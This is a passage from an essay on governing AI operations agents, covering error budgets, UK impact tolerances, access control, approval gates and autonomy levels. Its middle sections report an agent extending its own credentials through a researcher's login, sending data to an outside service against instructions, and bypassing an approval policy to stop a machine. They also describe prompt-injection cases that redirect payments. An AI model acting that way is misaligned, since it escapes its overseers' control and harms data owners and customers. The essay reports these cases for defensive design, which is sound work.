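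The usual safeguard against irreversible harm is a flat prohibition. The shop might forbid its agent to delete customer data, alter backups, send customer records outside the company or move money, however much of its budget remains. The service owner shouldn't be able to waive all of these alone, since a leak of card numbers also harms people and teams outside checkout. A prohibition can also block the right action. If the shop accidentally published a file of customer addresses, the agent should delete the public copy, but it would have to wake someone and ask first. A delay in a few unusual cases seems acceptable if it rules out the worst mistakes.

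Further problems arise when several agents share a budget. If the shop allows three agents 1,000 failures each, together they can cause 3,000 without any of them exceeding its limit. They can also interfere with each other, for example if one moves traffic into a region just as another restarts the servers there. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say that Google checks for concurrent actions before it lets an agent's change proceed. The service owner also needs one record of the failures all the agents have caused, and individual limits that add up to a total the owner would accept.

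It is less obvious what the agents should do when the whole service has no budget left. A strict freeze would disable the remediation agent in the months when the shop most needs repairs. Thurgood's exceptions for urgent faults and security fixes suggest a sensible compromise. If bad releases used up the budget, the agent could continue with urgent repairs but make no optional improvements. If the agent used up its own allowance, it should stop acting alone.

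The damage may also affect a service whose owner never agreed to it, such as the stock database. Google reports that people disagree about whether a team should freeze its releases when another team's service caused the failures, and notes that a freeze makes users happier. The stock team might therefore have to freeze its own releases because of somebody else's agent.

It would be fairer to get consent from the teams an agent might affect. The stock database's owner could set an allowance for harm from the checkout agent, and the agent would stop when it reached either service's limit. But in a large company, asking every affected team might take months, and some wouldn't reply. A default that allows the agent to add only a small load to other services would let work continue without treating silence as consent. SREs could help set this default because they often know which services share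 a database.

### Impact tolerance in UK finance

British financial regulators require a limit that addresses some of these gaps. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat customers and markets. Both require firms under these rules to set an impact tolerance for each important business service, such as making payments. An impact tolerance is "the maximum tolerable level of disruption" to that service. Firms must measure it in time and may also use other measures, such as the number of interrupted transactions.

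The FCA defines *impact tolerance* as the point at which any further disruption could cause intolerable harm to a client or endanger the financial system or markets. *Three peaks of consumer protection* (2023), an article by the law firm Browne Jacobson, explains that the FCA means harm from which consumers can't easily recover, such as when a firm cannot put a client back into the correct financial position. The PRA is more concerned with the survival of the firm, the protection of insurance policyholders and the stability of the financial system. It gives the example of a firm that looks after securities and judges that disruption would harm its clients after six hours but put its own soundness at risk only after eight.

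The PRA's rules require the board to approve the tolerances and review them regularly. The FCA's *SYSC 15A Operational resilience* requires the governing body to approve the written records that contain them. The directors needn't be technical experts. They decide how much harm the firm could survive and its customers could bear, which is a broader judgement than a service owner normally makes about failed requests.

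An error budget limits the total of many small failures over a month, and a team may use it up by releasing new features. An impact tolerance applies to a single disruption, and no firm should plan to use it up. The FCA expects firms to tell it if they exceed a tolerance. The PRA tells firms to assume a disruption will happen and to ignore its cause and probability when they set a tolerance. A bank would therefore choose the same tolerance whether it expected trouble from an agent, an engineer or a flood. An impact tolerance suits rare disasters better than an error budget does, because the board has to consider how bad one event could get even if everyone thinks it unlikely.

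Impact tolerances also cover wrong data. The PRA considers a service outside its tolerance if it keeps running without sufficient integrity, and says that continuing a service can sometimes do more harm than suspending it. If checkout is charging customers twice, the right response may be to close it, but every customer turned away would then count as a failed request. An agent limited only by its error budget would therefore use up that budget by closing checkout.

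The PRA also expects firms to consider the failure of other services that share the same resources, and the FCA lists the combined effect of several disruptions among the factors to weigh. Firms must also consider peak demand, which a 30-day average does not show.

The shop's chief executive could borrow this idea from banking and decide, for example, that no single disruption may close checkout for more than four hours. The 1,000 failures allowed to the agent should cause far less disruption than that limit permits. The service owner could then change the agent's allowance as they learned more about the agent, but would need the chief executive's agreement to risk exceeding the limit.

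### Does a budget license carelessness?

Some people will object that allowing for errors encourages more errors. *Error Budget*, a set of notes on Google's approach, says that an outage is not a "bad" thing and that the aim is to spend the budget on shipping features as fast as possible. An agent owner with the same attitude might see an allowance of 1,000 failed checkouts as harmless. If a recurring mistake caused 900 failed checkouts a month, they would have little reason to fix it, and customers would keep running into a fault that the shop already understood.

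The usual reply is that a service has a tolerance for disruption whether or not anyone states it. Google describes services with no formal objective and "an unspoken goal of 100% uptime", which no real service can meet. A shop that lets an agent restart servers has accepted some failed payments, even if nobody has said how many. If nobody sets a limit, whoever configures the agent in effect chooses one, and the service owner may discover it only after an outage. AWS presumably never decided that Kiro could interrupt a customer-facing system for 13 hours, but Kiro's permissions allowed it.

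I find this reply convincing for failures that customers can fix by trying again. It is a weaker defence of the budget as a whole, because people can still be less careful with a stated allowance than with an unstated one. The shop can reduce that risk by reviewing large mistakes even when the agent has plenty of budget left. If it applied Thurgood's 20% rule to the agent's share, any single action that broke more than 200 checkouts would require a postmortem.

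## Who decides what an agent can reach?

An access limit is an enforced bound on the systems, data and operations an agent can reach. It determines, for example, whether the shop's remediation agent can restart the stock database or only checkout. It rules out some harms in advance, whereas a disruption limit takes effect after an agent has started to do harm. Giving an agent access involves three decisions, which belong to different people.

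### Policy, consent and configuration

The security team usually writes the access policy, which sets out what any agent in the company may reach and under what conditions. The shop's policy might forbid all agents to read card numbers and require their credentials to expire within an hour. Security teams suit this job because they think about attackers and deal with every system. But a general policy can't settle whether the remediation agent may restart the stock database. The database's owner must consent to that, since they will have to answer for it if the database comes back with the wrong stock levels.

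An engineer, often on the agent's own team, then configures the credential by creating an account for the agent, attaching permissions and connecting it to the systems. This is the only one of the three steps that changes what the agent can do. Suppose the stock team agreed that the agent could read stock levels, but the nearest ready-made role also allows changes. If the engineer picks that role to save time, the agent can change stock levels, whatever the other two parties decided. The engineer therefore controls the agent's access but has very little authority to decide it. They should have the right to grant less than the policy and the owner allow, but never more.

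Software can enforce part of this division. According to Microsoft's *Manage Agent Permissions and Resources*, only someone with an Owner or User Access Administrator role on a resource group (a named collection of cloud resources) can add that group to Azure SRE Agent's scope. An engineer without the role has to ask someone who has it, but this works as consent only if the right people hold the role. If a central platform team is "Owner" of every group, the stock team may never hear that the agent can now reach its database.

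Microsoft's identity service for agents, Entra Agent ID, divides responsibility for an agent differently. Each agent must have a sponsor, who answers for its purpose, requests access on its behalf and gives the business reason. It may also have an owner, who manages its credentials and configuration, according to Microsoft. Together, they do the job of the agent owner in the checkout example. Neither represents the teams whose systems the agent will touch, so the shop could fill both roles without anyone asking the stock team. One person can also hold both roles. If someone creates an agent without naming a sponsor, the service normally makes the creator the sponsor, so an engineer who creates an agent and sets up its credential also vouches for the need for it.

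### How permission creeps

Suppose the shop does everything properly in March. The policy allows the agent to read operational data, the stock team consents, and an engineer configures exactly that. In May, during an outage, the engineer adds permission to restart the stock database. The fix works, and nobody removes the permission. In July, another team puts a database of customer addresses into the same resource group, so the agent can read that too. In September, the agent's owner switches it to a cheaper model. Every step was reasonable, but nobody has decided that an agent running this model should be able to restart the stock database and read customers' addresses.

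Some products make access easier to widen than to narrow. When a customer adds a resource group to Azure SRE Agent, the agent's account automatically receives the roles it already holds elsewhere. Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* says that customers can't remove individual permissions this way, only the entire group. A team that wants to withdraw one risky permission might therefore have to give up useful ones too, and will be tempted to leave the agent's access unchanged.

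The labels can also mislead. Even at the "Reader" level, the agent gets a role that lets it close alerts and change monitoring settings across a whole subscription, which can contain many teams' services. A service owner who agreed to a read-only agent probably didn't expect that it could close their alerts. For the higher level, "Privileged", Microsoft advises customers to wait until "you trust the agent's behavior". It matters a lot whose trust this is, because the agent's team sees every successful repair and is likely to be satisfied well before the stock team, which may notice the agent only when something breaks.

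An agent's access can grow without any action by the company. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools, which third parties may operate. Microsoft found that a tool server could silently expand what it offered after a customer had approved it, and that the protocol had no way to detect the change.

It is unclear how common this is. Microsoft said in November 2025 that few organisations understood how many agents they had, but it gave no figures and was launching a product to find agents. In one documented case, PocketOS lost its database through a token whose reach nobody had checked.

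The simplest remedy is an expiry date. The shop could let the agent's permission to change the stock database lapse after 90 days unless the stock team renews it, and show that team which permissions the agent has used. The agent's team should not decide on renewals, because it has an incentive to approve them. A permission might still lapse when the shop needs it, and owners who receive dozens of renewal requests will approve them without reading. Both problems are smaller if only the permissions to change things expire quickly.

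Withdrawing a permission must also affect work in progress. For long tasks that pass between agents, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that a change in permissions interrupt the agents, because a check at the start of the task would miss the change. Otherwise, an agent halfway through a 40-minute repair could keep restarting the stock database after the database's owner had withdrawn permission.

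### Three failures at Microsoft

Microsoft has published an account of what went wrong in a year of running its Azure SRE Agent in production. None of the failures involved an attacker. The account omits dates and customers' names, and it leads up to a description of how Microsoft improved the product. But few companies describe their agents' failures in this much detail, and these failures reflect badly on the product.

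In an early test, the agent's temporary access to a code-hosting service expired. The system supervising the agent should have supplied a new credential. Instead, the agent worked out how to request one itself, got a researcher to complete the login and stored the credential to use later. A person who completes a login because a tool asks them to may not realise that they are extending the tool's access, or may not have the right to extend it. Such requests should go to whoever is responsible for the agent's credentials, and only they should be able to grant them.

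In the second case, the agent had to interpret a screenshot attached to an alert but had no tool for reading images. It found a free text-recognition service on the internet and sent the image there. This was a test image, but a real one could have contained customer data. The data's owner and the security team normally decide whether to send customer data to a new outside company. Microsoft had instructed the agent not to do this, but the agent's network allowed it, so the owner and the security team had no effective way to control that decision.

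The third failure involved a credential that a customer had left in its own code. The agent came across this credential while investigating and repeated it in its report. It also stored a copy in its memory, along with a warning against using it. The warning was well-meant, but the agent had still copied the credential. The owner of a leaked credential can't replace it without knowing about the leak, so the agent's owner needs a duty to tell them, even when the agent hasn't used the credential. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes secrets from a tool's output before the model reads it, but such a filter can only remove secrets that it recognises.

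The account includes a fourth failure, a wrongly stopped virtual machine, which was more a problem of approval than of access. Four anecdotes don't show how often such failures happen. Microsoft says it runs more than 1,300 of these agents across its own services, so these failures could be very rare or just the most instructive of many.

### From a written policy to an enforced limit

Four mechanisms can turn the decisions about access into limits that hold when the agent misbehaves.

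The agent first needs an identity of its own. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that Google forbids agents to use their developers' standing credentials, because one bad prompt could then bring down infrastructure around the world. Each agent must have an identity distinct from any person's and receives access only when it needs it. AWS, by contrast, gave Kiro the permissions of the engineer using it. A separate identity lets the shop give its agent less access than an SRE has, see in the logs whether the agent or the SRE restarted a server, and lock out the agent without locking out the SRE.

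Microsoft's product also has a separate identity, and Microsoft announced at its Ignite 2026 conference that the agent would get one in Entra as well. But the product still allows on-behalf-of requests, which Google's rule might not. Borrowing an administrator's access for one operation is much safer than holding a standing credential, because someone has to agree each time. But during that operation the agent has the administrator's access, which may be far broader than the owner of the affected system would have granted to an agent.

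Next come credentials that are useful for one task only. In Microsoft's design, the agent's tools run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that never holds a real password or token. Suppose the agent wants to fetch the code for the last good version of checkout:

1. The tool asks for a credential in the usual way and receives a placeholder.
2. The tool sends its request, with the placeholder, to a proxy outside the sandbox.
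3. The proxy checks that the placeholder belongs to this call, this destination and this operation.
4. If so, the proxy inserts a real, short-lived credential and forwards the request.
5. The placeholder stops working as soon as the request is complete.

Anyone who steals the placeholder cannot use it elsewhere. A short-lived credential would protect the shop less well, because Azure's standard tokens last about an hour, according to Microsoft, and an agent can make hundreds of tool calls in a single incident.

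The third mechanism is default-deny networking, which blocks every connection except those explicitly allowed. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) applies it to agents on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines. The example agent can reach the model, a gateway to its tools and the service that looks up network addresses. It has no direct connection to the server that controls Kubernetes, so every change it makes has to go through the gateway. Under such a rule, Microsoft's agent could still have tried to send the screenshot to an outside company, but the connection would have failed.

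Microsoft says it now blocks outgoing connections by default for this reason, but its customers' agents may not. Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent network integration (preview)* lists "unrestricted" as the default mode, in which the agent can reach any address on the internet, and recommends the strictest mode for production. Someone with the agent's administrator role has to change the mode. If the shop's security team wrote the policy but an engineer on the agent's team holds that role, the security team should check which mode the agent is using.

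Finally, the controls must run where the agent can't alter them. Microsoft's first design ran the agent's code on the same machine as its controls, which let the agent study the login process and repeat it. Podala Narasimha puts some rules in the Kubernetes server. They let agents change the number of running copies of a service, but not reduce it to zero or delete the service. Since the server checks every request, the rules still apply if the agent steals a token and bypasses the gateway. He reports no measurements, so the only evidence for the design is his reasoning.

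This kind of enforcement also gives the system owner a stronger form of consent. The stock team could set its own database to reject restart requests from the checkout agent, so it would no longer depend on an engineer in another team to configure the agent as agreed.

### Borrowing an agent's power

When many people share an agent, even a well-configured one can give some of them access they shouldn't have. This problem, known as the confused deputy, is decades older than AI agents. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells the classic example. A compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write to a protected directory that also contained a billing file. A user without that permission named the billing file as the output file, and the compiler overwrote it. The compiler, as the deputy, used its own permission to do something the user wasn't allowed to do.

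People need no technical skill to get data through an agent that they aren't allowed to access themselves. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an employee who can't open the personnel database asks an agent to show all employees' salaries. The agent can open the database, so it answers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever gives them instructions, so models are also poorly equipped to notice the problem.

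An agent can act on a request that no user made. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text asking for a payment, and the agent passes this request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user authorised only reading. The payment system receives a valid credential and pays. It can verify which agent is calling, but not whether the user wanted a payment.

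Under Microsoft's rule for preventing this, the agent's environment may narrow the caller's authority, but the agent must never widen it. Tallam expresses the same idea as an intersection of permission sets, so an operation can go ahead only if everyone in the chain, from the person who asked to the last agent, has permission for it.

Suppose a support engineer at the shop asks the remediation agent to look into slow payments, and it passes part of the work to a log-analysis agent. Their permissions are:

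- Support engineer: E = {read checkout logs, restart a checkout instance, read customer orders}
- Remediation agent: R = {read checkout logs, restart a checkout instance, shift traffic, roll back checkout}
- Log-analysis agent: L = {read checkout logs, read stock database logs}

| Operation | Through the remediation agent (E ∩ R) | Through both agents (E ∩ R ∩ L) |
|---|---|---|
| Read checkout logs | Yes | Yes |
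| Restart a checkout instance | Yes | No |
| Roll back checkout | No | No |
| Read customer orders | No | No |
| Read stock database logs | No | No |

Because the engineer doesn't have permission to roll back checkout, they can't do it through the agent and would have to ask someone who has that right. The agent can't use the engineer's access to customer orders, so an instruction planted in a log file couldn't make the agent copy them. Podala Narasimha suggests giving the agent a token that names both the user and the agent, so that each system can check the permissions of both.

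The intersection limits an agent less when an alert starts it, because there is no caller whose permissions could narrow the agent's own. The agent's own permissions are then the only limit, so the system owners' consent to them matters more. The rule also leaves open some questions about delegation. *DelegateGuard* (2026) lists two: whether an agent may pass its authority on, and whether that authority survives after someone revokes the original grant. For anything that changes production, it is surely safer for the delegated authority to end with the original grant.

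A shared agent also has shared memory, so someone with little authority could teach it a habit that later affects the session of a colleague with more. Microsoft's account describes four roles that address this risk. Readers can observe the agent but not direct it. Users can chat with it but not change how it behaves for others. Operators manage what everyone shares, such as its connections, but can't approve high-privilege actions. Administrators can approve those actions or delegate that authority. A person's role determines which tools, memory and credentials the agent has while it works for them, so the limits don't depend on the model keeping track of who is asking.

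The division between operators and administrators is valuable because it separates configuring the agent from approving what it does. However, one version of Microsoft's documentation for the product lists only readers, standard users and administrators. In that version, administrators approve actions, manage connections and choose which resources the agent covers, and whoever creates the agent automatically becomes an administrator. A single engineer could therefore configure the agent and approve its actions, and would need someone else only to add a resource group they don't control. Standard users can also upload documents to the agent's knowledge base, which seems inconsistent with the principle that users don't change shared behaviour. An organisation that wants four roles may have to create the missing separation itself, starting by deciding who holds the administrator role once the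 agent is running.

### Why limits should attach to effects

Companies often control an agent by choosing its tools. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) explains that giving an agent a refund tool, for example, doesn't settle whether it may send a particular amount to a particular account. Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of three popular toolkits for building agents. By default, all three checked that the tool existed or limited which tools the agent could use, but none checked the amount or recipient against a policy. In his demonstration, an instruction to redirect payments to an attacker's account went through.

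His remedy is to check every call against a list of permitted recipients and a maximum amount. People set both, and the model can't influence them. The check blocked every unauthorised call in his tests, though he designed both the check and the tests. Because the maximum applies to each call separately, an agent could still exceed it in total by making several calls.

In Tallam's example of a support agent, the company requires a person to approve refunds above a certain amount, say $200, and a customer wants $450. The agent could issue three credits of $150 each, or extend the customer's subscription by a period worth $450. Either would cost the company $450 without triggering the approval rule.

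Tallam would base the limit on an action's effect, requiring approval for anything that gives value to a customer, whichever tool the agent uses. Taken literally, this means a person would have to approve even a $5 credit, and he acknowledges that too many such requests would make support worse. A running total might work better. The agent could give each customer up to $200 a month in refunds, credits and extensions combined, and would need approval to give more. Some customers with several genuine returns would have to wait, but splitting a payment would no longer get around the limit. Tallam has tested parts of his policy software but not the whole design with a live agent.

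The same reasoning applies to infrastructure. Podala Narasimha's rule against reducing a service to zero copies would still let an agent cut checkout from 40 copies to one, which would leave most customers no better off than if it had cut them all. Google's approach limits the effect more directly. An agent must send any request to take a group of servers out of service to a control system, which checks that enough capacity will remain and limits how quickly such changes can happen. The system applies the same checks to requests from people.

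Writing effect-based limits takes more people. The service owner can list the outcomes that customers must not suffer, such as the service running out of capacity or checkout reverting to an older version. SREs are more likely to know the technical routes to each outcome. The security team can then write the policy and test it. Even together, they will miss some routes. Microsoft admits that, until a recent fix, its agent could perform a blocked action through another channel. The three parties should therefore look for routes again whenever the agent gets a new tool.

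### Do tight limits make agents useless?

Limiting what an agent can reach makes it safer but also less able to make repairs. *Insuring Every Action* (2026), a proposal for pricing agents' risks, simulates a customer-service agent that lost $302 on average when unrestricted. A strict setting reduced the loss to $13 but left the agent with only about a fifth of its authority. The simulation also charged for refusing legitimate requests. Without that charge, the control would have become a "block everything" filter, which would have scored well on safety but been worthless to the business. A security team that is held responsible for breaches but not for failed repairs has much the same incentive to block everything.

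Permissions needn't reduce an agent's usefulness that much. Tallam cites results for CaMeL, a defence that uses permissions to stop agents from sending data where it shouldn't go. An agent with this defence completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% without it. How much the seven-point drop matters depends on which tasks the agent fails. The shop would mind missing some routine reports much less than missing the rollbacks that end outages.

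Excessive limits might also lead teams to use unofficial agents. An engineer who has waited three weeks for permission could run a coding agent on a laptop under their own login, which Google's rule forbids. The shop's official agent would look well controlled while a less visible one had the engineer's full access. There is little direct evidence of how often this happens, but it probably happens sometimes.

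Microsoft replies that stronger enforcement outside the agent permits more autonomy. Its agent can install software, run programs and inspect files freely inside the sandbox, because the boundary controls what can leave and which credentials apply. This argument is convincing for investigation, where the agent can try many things without affecting customers, but less so for repairs. At the time of the account, Microsoft required a person to approve every change to production and blocked deletions. It was still building the part that would let low-risk changes go ahead without approval, and it gave no figures for how much more the agent could do under the new design.

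Outside enforcement also creates work. Some firewalls identify websites by numerical addresses, and the addresses of services such as GitHub, which hosts code, change often. Microsoft warns that an outdated address list will break the agent, so the product has switches that let some traffic bypass the customer's network controls. Microsoft intends these switches for temporary use, but leaving them on without review would be another form of permission creep. The agent's administrators control the switches, so the shop would be wise to require the security team's agreement and an end date each time one is turned on.

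The shop could also hold the security team accountable for delays. The team might have to decide on each access request within two days, and offer a narrower or temporary permission when it can't agree to the full one. If a missing permission prolongs a checkout outage, the team's next review of that permission should include both the number of failed checkout requests and the team's estimate of what an attacker could have done with the permission.

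## Who approves an agent's actions, and who may widen its autonomy?

An approval gate holds an agent's action until an authorised person or system approves it. At 3 a.m. the shop's remediation agent already has the access it needs to roll back checkout, and the gate determines whether it does so at once or wakes somebody first. The approver can judge that rollback from the logs, but a decision to let future rollbacks proceed without approval covers cases nobody has seen yet. The SRE on call may therefore be the right person to approve the rollback but not to remove the approval requirement.

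### One approval or a standing right

Many tools combine both decisions in one prompt, which lets the user allow an action once or from now on. People often choose the broader option for reasons that have little to do with trust. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of 16 people who use AI agents, 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts. An SRE who did this when asked to approve a checkout rollback at 3 a.m. would give the agent standing permission to roll back checkout.

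A long record of approvals isn't a safe basis for a standing right either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, argues that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving. If the shop's SREs approve 50 rollbacks in a row, the record doesn't show whether they checked all of them or none.

Deciding in advance is also hard. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action as it came up. A second group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. The second group blocked about 20 percentage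 points less of the overreach than the first. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day, and they approved most of the overreach.

Yan compared whole designs, so the study can't show which feature made the difference. Engineers might also do better. But the shop could easily write the same kind of policy. A rule that the agent must always ask only establishes that whoever is awake will decide, even though it looks cautious.

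### Google's five levels of autonomy

Papapanagiotou and colleagues set out the scale that Google uses to describe how far an AI system may go without a person.

| Level | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Raises the alert | Investigate, choose a repair and carry it out |
| L1 | Also investigates and suggests a cause or a repair | Approve the repair and carry it out |
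| L2 | Also carries out the repair | Approve each plan first |
| L3 | Acts without approval in specific, well-defined cases | Handle anything new or complicated |
| L4 | Manages the whole incident, and tries another repair if the first one fails | Nothing that the process requires |

Google treats the step from L2 to L3 as critical because, from L3 on, the agent changes live systems without anyone approving the change at the time. An agent must show high precision and reliability to reach L3, and must also handle long, changing incidents to reach L4.

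When the white paper came out in 2026, Google's AI Operator worked at L2 for critical operations and L3 for minor incidents. An autonomy level therefore applies to a kind of action rather than to the whole agent. The shop's agent could restart a single checkout instance at L3 and still need approval for every rollback.

The white paper doesn't define a minor incident, and whoever defines it decides how much the agent does alone. At the shop, the service owner has a good claim to define it, because a restart that looks minor to an SRE could interrupt hundreds of payments in the first minutes of a sale.

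### How Google checks a plan before it runs

AI Operator can't carry out its own repairs directly. It sends them to a separate control layer called Actus, which works roughly as follows:

1. AI Operator requests a repair, and Actus turns the request into a concrete plan.
2. Actus performs a dry run, which predicts the plan's effects without changing anything.
3. It checks that the plan addresses an open incident and doesn't clash with another action.
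4. If the risk is elevated or production looks abnormal, Actus lowers the request from L3 to L2 and asks an SRE to approve it.
5. Otherwise, Actus carries out the plan.

So an agent at L3 may act alone only while conditions are fairly normal. Moving traffic out of a region might go ahead automatically on a quiet night but need approval at peak time. The threshold for "elevated" risk probably matters more than the agent's assigned level, because if the shop set it very high, the agent would almost never need approval. Google doesn't publish its threshold. SREs can also withdraw L3 permission from every agent at once in an emergency.

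A dry run is useful only to the extent that it correctly predicts what an action will do. For the 3 a.m. rollback, it might correctly show which servers will restart and which version they will run, but not show that the old version can't read records written by the new one.

Google decides when an agent is ready for L3 by testing it against "Golden" data, records of past incidents for which human experts have verified the right repair. It runs automated tests every night on recent incidents. A repair counts as correct only if it matches the verified one exactly, including details such as the program and version, so a vague suggestion to "roll back" fails. An agent advances only for specific scenarios, after sustained and statistically significant success. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't give the pass mark or AI Operator's score, or say who approves the promotion.

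The way Google collects the data is a weak point in the method. When an on-call engineer declares an incident mitigated, software suggests a description of the repair, which the engineer can accept, change or reject. This saves work, but a tired engineer may accept a wrong description. The mistake would then enter the records that Google uses to decide which repairs no longer need an engineer's approval.

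### The virtual machine that Microsoft's agent stopped

Microsoft set its agent's permissions by type of operation. The agent could read freely, needed approval for every change, and was blocked from deleting anything. The rule is easy to understand and check, but it requires the same approval for restarting a disposable test machine as for restarting a payments database.

The fourth failure in Microsoft's account of its agent concerned a virtual machine, a simulated computer that customers rent in the cloud. Microsoft had told the agent to complete five safety checks before deallocating such a machine, which means stopping it and releasing its hardware. Once, the logging service failed when the agent had done only three. The agent matched the situation to an earlier one in which deallocation had been safe and went ahead through a route that the approval policy didn't cover, when it should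 have stopped and asked someone. Microsoft doesn't say what the machine was running or whether its loss harmed anyone.

Closing the uncovered route would have forced the agent to ask for approval, but that might not have been enough. If the prompt had shown only a request to deallocate a certain machine, the approver could not have known that two of the five checks were missing and might reasonably have assumed that the agent had done them all.

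Microsoft concluded that people should approve an operation, its target and its evidence together. At the shop, a request to "roll back checkout" would contain too little information. A better request would name both versions, show that payments began to fail after the release, and include a test of whether the old version can read the new records. The SRE on call already doubts that it can, and the request would either resolve that doubt or show that nobody has run the test. If the agent then chose a different version, or the test result turned out to be outdated, the approval would no longer apply.

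The request should also show when one person's approval isn't enough. The SRE doesn't know that the new release closed a security hole, but the release notes might mention it. If they do, the shop could require the security team's agreement as well. Approvers could also have more choices than yes or no. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an option in Amazon's Bedrock Agents that lets a person change an action's details before it runs. If the agent proposed shifting half the traffic, an SRE could use this option to reduce that to 1%.

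Some experimental evidence supports showing approvers more information. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to each decide on 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asked to send a file it had built from raw invoices. The request looked harmless on its own because both the recipient and the tool were permitted.

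Better prompts help people reject unsafe requests but don't make approval reliable. Volunteers who saw a bare prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Those who saw the exact details of the action approved 43%, and those who also saw the user's instructions and a full log approved about 33%. A fourth group saw the same facts as the third, with the combined consequence spelled out, and approved 24%, though the difference between these two groups could be due to chance. The fourth group also took about twice as long as the group with the bare prompt and rejected slightly more legitimate requests.

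### Who should hold the right to promote?

Promoting an agent means letting it do something alone that it previously needed approval to do. The agent owner gains most, because the agent then looks like a better investment. If the promotion goes badly, the service owner loses sales and the on-call engineers have to repair the damage.

The agent owner also knows the agent best, so they should propose promotions and supply the evidence, but they shouldn't make the decision. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a similar problem for individual users, who must oversee an agent while using it to pursue their own goals.

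The service owner has the strongest claim to decide whether to widen an agent's autonomy, because doing so changes how much disruption their customers are likely to face. But the owner may underestimate the work that a failed repair creates for the on-call SREs, so the SREs should be able to refuse. They aren't neutral either, since someone whom the agent has woken three nights in a row may support wider autonomy mainly to get more sleep.

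Lowering a level should require only one of them to agree, because a mistaken demotion causes some delays and interrupted nights, while a mistaken promotion can cause an outage. One cautious person could keep the agent at L2 forever, so the shop could require anyone who refuses a promotion to say what evidence would change their mind.

The shop should check an agent's diagnoses as well as count its successful repairs, or it could promote an agent that has mostly been lucky. In *SREGym* (2026), a set of simulated failures for testing repair agents, agents that had diagnosed a fault correctly repaired it 68% to 89% of the time. Agents that had diagnosed it wrongly still succeeded 22% to 62% of the time. Some recognised a familiar symptom and applied a repair that worked, without understanding the cause.

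It should also test the agent under heavy load. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) subjected agents to overlapping faults and noisy alerts over a sustained period. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100. The agents often located faults but rarely repaired them promptly as the load grew. Newer models may well do better, but an agent's success with single faults on quiet nights doesn't show that it can handle several at once.

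An agent can gain autonomy through changes that look like routine configuration. Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan (2026), in *From Assistance to Agency*, distinguish between an agent's authority to make a local repair, such as fixing a failed build, and its authority to change the rules of the release process, such as approval gates. None of the systems they examined let an agent change those rules without human approval, but they warn that small extensions can add up. For example, the shop might let its agent adjust how long it waits before a rollback, then the error rate that triggers one, and finally which rollbacks need approval. By then the agent would be setting its own level of autonomy.

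### Authority that can shrink again

The shop can guard against this drift by keeping its decisions in one register, with a named person who answers for each entry. It might start like this:

| Action | Level | Expires after | What reopens the decision sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart one checkout instance | L3 | Six months | Restarts that repeatedly fail to help |
| Shift up to 1% of traffic | L3 | Three months | A new region, or a change to the payments service |
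| Roll back checkout | L2 | Three months | A new model, or a change to how checkout stores orders |

When an L3 entry expires, the agent has to go back to asking for approval until the service owner renews the entry. Naming a person is more useful than naming a department, because somebody has to notice when a trigger occurs. The register doesn't enforce anything by itself, so the shop would still have to configure its software to match and check from time to time that it does.

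An expiry date on a promotion is a crude safeguard because the supporting evidence can become outdated the day after a renewal. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, published in November 2026, proposes adjusting an agent's authority continuously as the evidence changes. The person or organisation granting the authority would set a ceiling, and the agent's actual authority would rise and fall beneath it.

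The proposal distinguishes whether evidence is valid from whether it still applies. If a test in March showed that rollbacks were safe, its result is still valid after the order database changes, but it no longer applies. The agent would then lose permission to roll back changes without approval until a new test justified restoring it, even though nobody had edited the policy.

The proposal also covers approvals that become outdated while an action is waiting. Each change in the agent's authority gets a new number, and each action carries the number that was current when it was authorised. In the paper's example, an agent is authorised to make a financial trade under number 41. Before the trade leaves the queue, new evidence reduces the agent's trading limit and the number becomes 42. The system rejects the trade because it still carries number 41, and the agent has to seek authorisation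 again.

The paper reports tests of this design, but only in a prototype for financial trading with a simulated broker. The prototype reduced and restored authority in scripted scenarios and rejected stale actions. The tests don't show that the design would prevent harm in a live system or work for repairs to one. The design also relies on a person or system detecting the relevant change. If a change to the order database goes undetected, the agent keeps its authority.

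*The CASE Framework* (2026) recommends a simpler scheme, which widens an agent's autonomy while its error budget is healthy, returns to human review as the budget runs down, and halts all expansion when it is gone. The shop could apply this to the agent's allowance of 1,000 failed checkouts. But the budget is a poor guide to rare disasters, because it can look healthy in almost every month before one. It therefore seems sensible to let software lower the agent's level automatically, but to let only people raise it.

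### Do people read what they approve?

L2 protects the shop only if the approver pays attention. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, where approval prompts are far more frequent than they would be for rollbacks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most of the commands were probably safe, so these rates don't prove carelessness. But the same users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests they think harder about a whole plan than about each step.

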